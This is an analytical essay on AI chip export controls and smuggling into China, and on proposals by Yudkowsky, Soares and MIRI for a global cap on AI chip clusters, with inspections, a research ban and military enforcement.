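In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Under the rule, a company may ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to US customers. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that up to a million chips could go to China under the rule. Those chips would provide about four times as much computing power as Chinese factories could produce in the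 year.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. If all of them had been H200s and had arrived, these legal sales would have added about 880,000 H100-equivalents, more than the central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

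### What the remote-access rule requires

Chinese companies that could not buy H100s could still rent time on them in other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, restricts these rentals by placing conditions on the chips, which remain under American export rules after they leave the United States.

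The rule requires a seller to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. It covers companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The National Law Review (2026) calculates that only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 223 B300s, are needed to exceed it.

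A company at the limit would need about a year to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run, and Colossus 2 has nearly 2,000 times as much computing power as the limit allows. A company could therefore run experiments and modest services within the limit, but could not train a model that competes with the best.

BIS adds up the computing power of separate data centres that share resources and workloads, even if they are connected only digitally. A developer therefore cannot avoid the limit by splitting a training run between sites.

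A seller cannot protect itself by not asking questions, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. The seller must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also required when someone uses the remote access to train or supply models for a covered company.

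These duties continue after delivery. If a data centre later takes on enough Chinese customers to pass the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if someone else imported the chips. Operators that were already above the limit when the rule took effect have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), and BIS will decide case by case.

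The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online retailers and social media companies. It also does not cover data centres inside the United States, since chips there have never left the country. The rule therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting American chips there, though American investigators can easily reach such a site.

Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. A Malaysian firm with no Chinese customers may therefore have to wait for a licence that a nearby American-owned data centre does not need. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces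 a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies. The BIS document that introduced the licence requirement also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader scheme from January 2025 that the government had never enforced.

BIS may not have had the authority to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, but Congress never passed the bill. BIS maintains that a control from 2023 already required a licence whenever a covered company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. This will surprise many operators, given the earlier advice. In its announcement, BIS (2026) attributed the text of the new rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes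 as a sign of a split within the government.

### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so every total is extrapolated from known cases. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that about 140,000 reached China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS analysts took reported cases, chose plausible ranges for quantities such as order size, and ran a simulation that drew from those ranges many times. In the median result, smuggled chips supplied 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a range from 1% to 40%.

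The analysts separately searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though the analysts called these data patchy and probably unreliable. They calculated that smugglers had probably made around $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than double what BIS spent on enforcing export controls in a year.

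Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated this quantity in two ways. The first method starts with public allegations of diverted chips, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowers that figure because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year and gives a median of 700,000.

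The first result depends heavily on the detection rate, the share of diverted chips that investigators have found. Epoch assumes a central rate of 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers rates from 10% to 80% plausible. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents did reach China, the true total would be 1.5 million at a 10% detection rate and under 190,000 at 80%.

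Almost 90% of the alleged total comes from two cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Prosecutors had proved neither case when Epoch published its report. The rough agreement between the two methods is also less reassuring than it seems, because some of the same chips may be counted in both, and the market estimate takes several of its assumptions from CNAS.

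Trade statistics are a more independent check. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over the previous two calendar years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Supermicro case involves servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. If all the servers in the $3.2 billion gap contained similar AI chips at the same price, they would amount to roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. This covers only trade with Malaysia, so a total in the hundreds of thousands looks quite likely.

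### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's testimony

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia inventoried the company's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch estimates that the remaining 50,000 have the computing power of 111,000 H100s, because most seem to be newer models. That is almost 150 times the new limit on rented computing power. The allegation that the missing chips went to China remains unproven, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did.

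The New York Times reported that Commerce Department agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, the department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to its Entity List of restricted foreign buyers.

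Ten days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he conceded that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, "from our customers' customers' customer". Huang said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips and had found no proof against Megaspeed, though it was still investigating. He had also had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspected the executive of working for Chinese intelligence, but Huang said he did not believe this.

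Senators were not satisfied. At the hearing, Elizabeth Warren cited reports that Megaspeed's chips were turning up in a Shanghai data centre project, and she accused Huang of having lied when he said he had counted them all (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). House members who had questioned Nvidia's general counsel the day before said the counsel had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

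Even if Nvidia was merely careless, the case shows that a regulator can learn little from sales records. Nvidia had visited its customer's sites and still could not account for more than a third of the chips.

### The chip bills in the defence package

Congress may soon require better chip tracking. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The chip bills are not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

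The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November, three days before Huang's hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install Nvidia software that can locate chips for government audits. After that announcement, it will be hard for Nvidia to keep arguing that tracking is infeasible.

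The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a November version that would have made the ban permanent. The bill also covers remote access, which would help settle doubts about BIS's authority over it. The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies, then apply controls to foreign suppliers such as ASML, whose engineers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

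### What Chinese developers would have had

By the end of 2025, China had lawfully bought or domestically made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, judging by the proportions Epoch gives. Epoch's central estimate of smuggled compute is more than half that amount, which would make about a third of China's compute contraband. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives higher estimates of 2.7 million from a count of supply, including computing power Chinese companies used through Western cloud services, and 2.8 million from a separate analysis of workloads.

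The chips China could buy legally were poor value. Chinese customers paid almost $18 billion for H20s with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, or roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent. In mid-2025 smugglers sold about $1 billion of better chips for about $23,000 per H100-equivalent, by Epoch's conversion. The H20's memory makes it better at running models than this comparison suggests. But at the smugglers' price, $18 billion would have bought nearly 800,000 H100-equivalents. The limits on chip performance therefore left Chinese buyers with over half a million fewer H100-equivalents for the money they spent on H20s, a shortfall almost as large as the total smugglers delivered.

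Nobody knows what Chinese companies would have bought without controls. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, they owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that share had been falling. Including smuggled chips, it was about 8%. The table assumes a world total of 22 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch's statement that 660,000 is about 3% of the total, and gives results for three guesses at the share China would have had without controls.

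| China's share without controls | H100-equivalents | Part of the shortfall that smuggling made up | Compute left to China | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 million | 66% | 85% | 2 months |
| 15% | 3.3 million | 31% | 56% | 7 months |
| 20% | 4.4 million | 21% | 42% | 10 months |

The shortfall is the difference between what China would have had and the 1.2 million it lawfully obtained or made. The delay is how long algorithmic progress would take to make up for the missing compute, at the rate of 2.8-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues use. This measure is crude because it treats a whole country as one developer and leaves out rented computing power.

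Evaders did get restricted chips, as the slogan predicts, but probably not enough to cancel the rule's effect. Still, China had a large part of the compute it would have had without the controls. In the hypothetical example of 20 developers, the balance between careful and reckless ones recovered only when evaders were down to a sixth of their former compute, and nothing in the table shows a reduction close to that. If the purpose is to delay a rival by some months, the controls may well have achieved it, but they were never likely to keep advanced AI out of China.

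### Delays at Moonshot and Z.AI

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued a year earlier that the restrictions had not slowed China's progress, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025). He had a commercial reason to think so, and at least one Chinese developer expects the newest restriction to hurt.

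Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, trains them on rented computing power and prefers overseas providers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says the company expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. That forecast is for a complete cut-off, but the rule allows smaller rentals and leaves room for licences. Moonshot is also looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

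A rival, Z.AI, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. One source partly blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation, which had made it harder to train on their models' answers. The source said the new rule on remote access could push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards should mainly slow the refinement of existing models, while limits on remote access should affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. This difference might eventually help researchers separate the two effects, but both measures now seem to be delaying the same model at Z.AI.

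The effect of the chip controls is just as hard to isolate in the earlier record. The United States restricted chipmaking equipment, and Huawei in particular, before it restricted AI chips generally, so either policy may have caused a Chinese chip shortage. Since 2025 the Chinese government has also discouraged some imports. American companies might have stayed ahead without any controls, because they had more money and had started earlier. Scarcity may also have pushed Chinese engineers to find better methods. Z.AI says that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times its size. If that is true, better methods have made up for part of the delay caused by having fewer chips, but nobody knows whether Z.AI would have found the same improvements with plenty of hardware.

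### Did denial create a competitor?

The main practical argument against the controls is that they give China a reason to build its own chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, compares them to a law he voted for in 1998 that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers developed satellites without American parts in response, and the American industry suffered. He sees the same thing happening with Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. India's PARAM computers are another precedent for his argument.

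Counting chips makes Huawei look stronger than it is. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, against nearly seven million for the United States. If Huawei ships as many chips in the second half of the year as in the first, each chip would be equivalent to 5 to 14% of a B300. Feith also reports that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

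Chinese chips have been weakest at training. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. Officials encouraged the Chinese developer DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, but it failed to train its next model on them and had to delay the release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the shift to domestic chips could later leave China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

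The satellite argument may be right that export controls lead a country to develop substitutes, but wrong about how quickly. It is also weaker when the tools for making a substitute are controlled too. Refusing to sell a country chips while selling it much of the equipment to make them is probably the surest way to create a competitor. Chinese factories cannot freely buy the best lithography machines, but ASML still expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

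Selling China more chips might not keep it dependent on American suppliers. When the American government reopened H20 sales, the Chinese government told companies to avoid the chip. Supporters of sales can reply that China had learned from the earlier controls not to depend on American suppliers. They may be right, but if so, lifting the controls now would not restore the old dependence.

### The nonproliferation argument

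Chip controls can be justified by threats other than China. The main targets in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) are "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect AI to lower the barriers to making biological weapons and attacking critical infrastructure. They argue that because every government has reason to fear such attacks, rival powers share an interest in keeping the means away from rogue actors.

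They model their proposal on the control of uranium. They think advanced chips are scarce enough for states to track, whereas Yudkowsky thought the raw material of AI was already in every home. They use the term "compute security" to mean knowing reliably where high-end chips are and stopping smugglers from supplying rogue actors. Governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories, use chips that can report their location, and check that old chips are really out of use. They also want better protection for model weights (the files of trained parameters), because a thief could copy a finished model, and safeguards that stop people from misusing models.

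For great powers, Hendrycks and colleagues propose relying on the threat of sabotage instead. A state that saw a rival close to dominating the world through AI, or about to lose control of it, could sabotage the rival's project by cyberattack or even by striking its data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the situation between the leading states. So while they want the United States to compete with China and secure its own chip supply, their argument about terrorists is not a reason to deny chips to Chinese companies in general.

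The two aims can conflict. Epoch notes that selling controlled chips is legal inside China, and CNAS cites one smuggler's order for 2,400 H100s, more than three times the amount that now triggers the remote-access rule. The known buyers are mostly businesses, but compute security is supposed to prevent a market with hundreds of thousands of chips and no reliable record of who owns them. If Chinese companies could buy openly, Nvidia would at least know the first buyer of each chip, and a tracking system could start from that record. American officials cannot inspect chips already in China, so keeping those chips away from terrorists depends on the Chinese government.

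## Proposals to cap privately held clusters at a few AI chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky now wants to limit everyone, including governments, to clusters about the size of one server. In 2008 he declined to argue for any restriction on supercomputers. Export controls are narrower than his proposal, since they keep AI chips from a rival but leave domestic developers free to build.

In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, Anthony Berglas (2008) proposed limiting the production of ever more powerful computers to deprive any AI of processing power. He called this a crude solution that might delay humanity's destruction by a few decades or centuries. The proposal fitted poorly with his own view that AI lacked software more than hardware, and that a few clever insights might supply the software quite suddenly.

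### What Yudkowsky changed his mind about

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME magazine, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. Governments would shut down all large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and set a ceiling on training compute, lowering it as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he argued, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation.

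He repeated the demand in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task). In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he again made the demand and proposed collecting the chips that train and run large AIs in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He doesn't mention his old passage on supercomputers in either the article or the essay, so readers have to compare the texts to see which premises changed.

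Yudkowsky's view has changed most on what a dangerous AI needs. In 2008 he thought its raw material was already in every home. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page of the book's online supplement, he and Soares write that a cutting-edge AI needs an extraordinary number of highly specialised chips and a huge amount of electricity. They accept that a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years, but only if people keep improving chips and algorithms. In his old remark about tomorrow's laptop, Yudkowsky treated that progress as inevitable, but he now thinks governments could stop it.

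Yudkowsky has also given up on careful people building a safe AI first. In TIME he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, and that nobody had a plan for surviving it. He no longer thinks restraint in one place helps much. According to the 2026 essay, if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, his employers would replace him and the work would continue. In 2008 Yudkowsky did not mind who held the supercomputers because he thought the good guys could manage without them, but he now thinks nobody can use them safely to build superhuman AI.

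Yudkowsky's view of unanimous strategies did not change. In a note added to the TIME article, he wrote that the plan would be impossible if every country had to join voluntarily. The airstrikes he proposed would avoid this problem by letting a coalition of powerful countries enforce the halt on everyone else. In the terms of his 2008 chapter, this turned a unanimous strategy into a majoritarian one backed by force. In 2023 he was still pessimistic about politics and did not expect any government to adopt the plan, though by 2026 he had found some politicians more sensible than he had expected.

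### Eight chips or sixteen

In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal for an individual to own more than, say, eight unmonitored H100s. Eight chips fill one server, and nine, the smallest number this cap would forbid, would cost at least $270,000.

Supporters of a low cap admit that something would be lost. They argue for a low number because nobody knows how large a data centre can get before it becomes dangerous, and a limit that is too low hampers some people's interesting projects, while one that is too high kills everyone. This is a good reason for a safety margin, but it doesn't justify any particular number, because the same reasoning would support lowering the cap from eight chips to seven, and from seven to none.

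A draft treaty offers more practical reasons. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had adapted parts of the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), is much more detailed. It sets the cap at 16 H100-equivalents, with the option of lowering it to eight.

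Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyists would exceed the cap. Scher and colleagues would have preferred a lower cap but doubted anyone could enforce it. They think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The cap also has to fit the draft's limits on training. The times below assume that the owner uses 8-bit numbers and gets half the chips' peak speed.

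| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Up to 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than 10 weeks |

These rules would have required approval for GPT-3 (2020) and banned Google's PaLM (2022). Scher and colleagues set the limit below the best models of 2025 to account for improvements in methods before and after the agreement starts.

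A cap of a few chips does not leave a large safety margin. One owner with legal hardware could finish a forbidden training run in two years, and ten owners pooling their chips over the internet might need only ten weeks. Pooling would be illegal because the draft counts chips that share a workload as one cluster, but an inspector would have to notice the cooperation, since each site would look lawful.

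### How the draft agreement would work

The United States and China would lead a coalition that would ideally include nearly every state. The two countries would form its Executive Council, which could later admit others. A technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits.

Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster above the cap, move it to a declared site and submit a register of each cluster's location, its chips and their serial numbers, and how they are linked. The member would update the register every 90 days. The proposal's own timetable expects authorities to locate clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but allows two years for the rest. Under that timetable, most members would miss the 120-day deadline for small clusters.

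Owners would still own their chips. A large data centre would normally stay where it is and accept monitoring. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move them to a shared, secure site and use them remotely, and governments could offer compensation or cheap electricity in return. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips is not enough, even though old chips will soon be a small share of the total, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If inspectors missed 1% of the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025, about 220,000 would go unmonitored, more than Colossus had in early 2025. By the draft's estimate, 100,000 H100s can pass the 10^24 limit in less than three hours.

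At declared sites, inspectors would have to distinguish running a finished model, which is allowed, from training a large new one. They could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. They could also require slow cables between the chips, because with 2025 methods, training a model needs far more communication between chips than running one. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The technical body would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and factories it could not monitor would have to stop making them.

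The coalition would rely mainly on its members' intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers to catch hidden projects, and members would offer the whistleblowers asylum. It could also demand entry to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Every member of the Executive Council would have to consent to an inspection, so as written the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. This is a serious gap because those two countries are the most able to run a secret project.

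Punishments would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre, whether or not the target country had joined. The attacking member would have to say publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression.

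### Why the cap comes with a research ban

A cap on hardware gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about two and a half years one H100 could do work that once took 16. A regulator who wanted to keep the same abilities out of reach would then have to monitor individual chips and, soon afterwards, ordinary gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

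Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer design gave about two years' worth of improvement at once, according to one cited estimate. Gradual progress would at least give warning that the cap was failing, but a jump might not.

The draft would therefore restrict research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish any research on the prohibited list. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. Larger training runs could use only approved methods, so a new technique in a declared run would be evidence of forbidden research.

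In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a ban on publishing clever new algorithms would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. They would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. The 1999 nanotechnology guidelines argued against even a 99.99% effective ban, but they assumed the research needed no large infrastructure. If AI needs such infrastructure, a few researchers who broke the ban would still lack the chips to use their ideas on a large scale.

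The two restrictions therefore depend on each other. Small clusters become dangerous if the research ban fails, and if the cap fails, anyone with a large cluster can build dangerous AI using old algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the ban won't stop all research, since no law can stop scientists from thinking. People could also find more efficient methods by studying existing language models. Together, the two restrictions would probably slow progress a great deal, but they would not work forever, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that they would.

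### Who would still have more power

A cap on everyone directly addresses the charge of uneven distribution. Licences and export controls let some people lawfully hold what others cannot. Under the draft, no company, army or favoured state could train a large general-purpose model, so only someone who evaded the rules would gain an advantage in new AI.

The authors also reject the main premise of the "only outlaws" objection, that compliance would leave people less protected. They think some AI-assisted attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, would be cheap to carry out and impossible to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers might have better tools for a while. They think it would be reckless to rely on early AI systems to solve the safety problem, because those systems might themselves be unsafe.

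Whether anyone can build a safe superintelligence yet matters more than the exact number of chips a cap allows. If nobody can, as the cap's supporters argue, careful developers give up nothing that would have stopped a reckless one. If the supporters are wrong, the cap would remove a defence while a hidden project kept going.

Much of the remaining inequality is between governments. The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, and together they could amend the agreement without the other members' consent. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors. A Brazilian university training a model as large as GPT-3 would therefore need approval from both countries, unless it was exempt. Military and intelligence data centres could get less intrusive inspections than civilian ones.

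The cap would also preserve existing advantages. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and people could keep running them. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download them, but a company that keeps its model secret would own one that no newcomer could lawfully match. This would be much less dangerous than a monopoly on superintelligence, but power would still be distributed far from equally.

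### The comparison with uranium

In 2008 Yudkowsky used uranium to explain why AI would be hard to control, but in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he uses nuclear weapons as evidence that control is possible. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb. But for decades the weapons spread much more slowly than pessimists had feared, and ordinary people did not have to take orders from nuclear inspectors.

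AI chips, though, have far more ordinary uses than uranium does. Large quantities of uranium are mainly used to make bombs or generate electricity, and inspectors can watch a power station without knowing anything about the people who use its electricity. To rule out a forbidden use of AI chips, an inspector has to learn something about what the customers are doing.

Measuring electricity or slowing the cables between chips would reveal little about a customer's business. Rerunning a company's work would reveal much more, as would showing inspectors all the code and data for a larger training run, which the draft requires. The draft has confidentiality rules, but a company would still have to trust inspectors from a rival country with its trade secrets. A chip cap would not require full access to everyone's computing, but it would intrude on far more businesses than nuclear inspections do.

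Another weakness of the nuclear precedent is that the world survived even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from building bombs. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a full nuclear war, so by their own standard the cap has to work better than the treaty did.

### Would enforcement need a surveillance state?

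In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers the charge that chip rules lead to a surveillance state. He defends Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Either country could eventually halt the chips remotely, and the size of each training run would be public.

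Alexander compares this with American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, submit to inspections and record each sale. Doctors and patients find the rules very annoying, but a month's supply costs $14 and the country has not become a police state. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of industries by regulatory burden to the 95th. He adds that the Trump administration introduced several stricter-sounding chip rules in January 2026, including bank-style identity checks on customers, and that few people had noticed.

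As for home computers, he cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers working together. Nobody could organise that secretly. If consumer hardware output approached twice its current level, governments might tax it or require chips that cannot train AI. He concedes that this would be a drawback, as would the plan's ban on training new open-weight models. Enthusiasts who value control over their own machines have reason to dislike both. A chip that cannot train AI may also be hard to design, since graphics use much the same arithmetic.

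Alexander's reply works well for factories and giant data centres, which are few and belong to rich companies, but it doesn't cover a cap of eight or 16 chips. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so electricity records would not reveal them. To find clusters this small, Scher and colleagues would rely heavily on sales records, interviews, informants, monitoring of black markets and sting operations. Alexander himself cites the cocaine ban as one whose enforcement led to no-knock raids and armed cartels. Searching for hidden servers would involve far fewer people, but some of the methods are the same.

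The research ban would be even more intrusive because it targets people. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, by the draft's estimate, but tens of thousands of people attend the main conferences. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a commentary on an earlier proposal, treats hardware limits as by far the easiest to reconcile with individual rights, partly because a FLOP limit can apply equally to every company. It objects to the control over engineers and researchers that limits on software and publication would require. Someone could reasonably accept the cap and reject the research ban for that reason, but would then have to explain how the cap would remain effective as algorithms improve.

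### Cheating states and powerful governments

In their draft, Scher and colleagues assume that states will be tempted to cheat. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore want rules that do not depend on trust, and hope that fear of superintelligence will discourage cheating and encourage insiders to report secret projects.

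Yudkowsky uses North Korea as an example of a state that defies the ban. It has about 50 nuclear weapons, and he imagines it stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. He says the great powers should warn North Korea that they are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts that it would respond with nuclear weapons, because it would not survive the retaliation. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent, but Iraq was a much easier target because it had no nuclear weapons.

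It is harder to see who would enforce the ban against China or the United States. Either could withdraw its cooperation or threaten war, and a war between them might be as deadly as some of the AI accidents the agreement is meant to prevent. The "only outlaws" argument would again apply in full if leaders ever had to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, which Scher and colleagues admit could happen.

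Smuggled chips make secret projects more plausible. The draft estimates that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already been smuggled into China, a range that includes Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would have to depend on the Chinese government to find them, but it would have a reason to look under an agreement that also bound the United States.

Other critics worry less about cheating than about how governments would use so much control. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that governments already ban dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would add little to their power. This understates the change, because chemical weapons have few civilian uses, while the draft would give governments continuous access to machines that a large part of the economy depends on. That access might be very useful to a leader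 trying to escape democratic control.

The draft argues more convincingly that the present course could concentrate power even more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This should persuade readers who think such an AI is possible soon. It adds little for readers who accept the draft's claim that nobody could control a superintelligence, since they already have a stronger reason to support the ban. For readers who expect AI to develop slowly and remain manageable, the power that governments would gain is a real drawback with little to offset it.

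### If the cap collapsed

The agreement would have no expiry date, and its proponents think the halt may need to last for decades. Meanwhile, the world would keep its large data centres to run older models. A country that expelled the inspectors could immediately use its data centres for training. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could pass the 10^24 limit in about half an hour if all its chips worked together. In a month it could complete a run about 1,500 times the limit. Researchers might also have ideas they had been forbidden to test.

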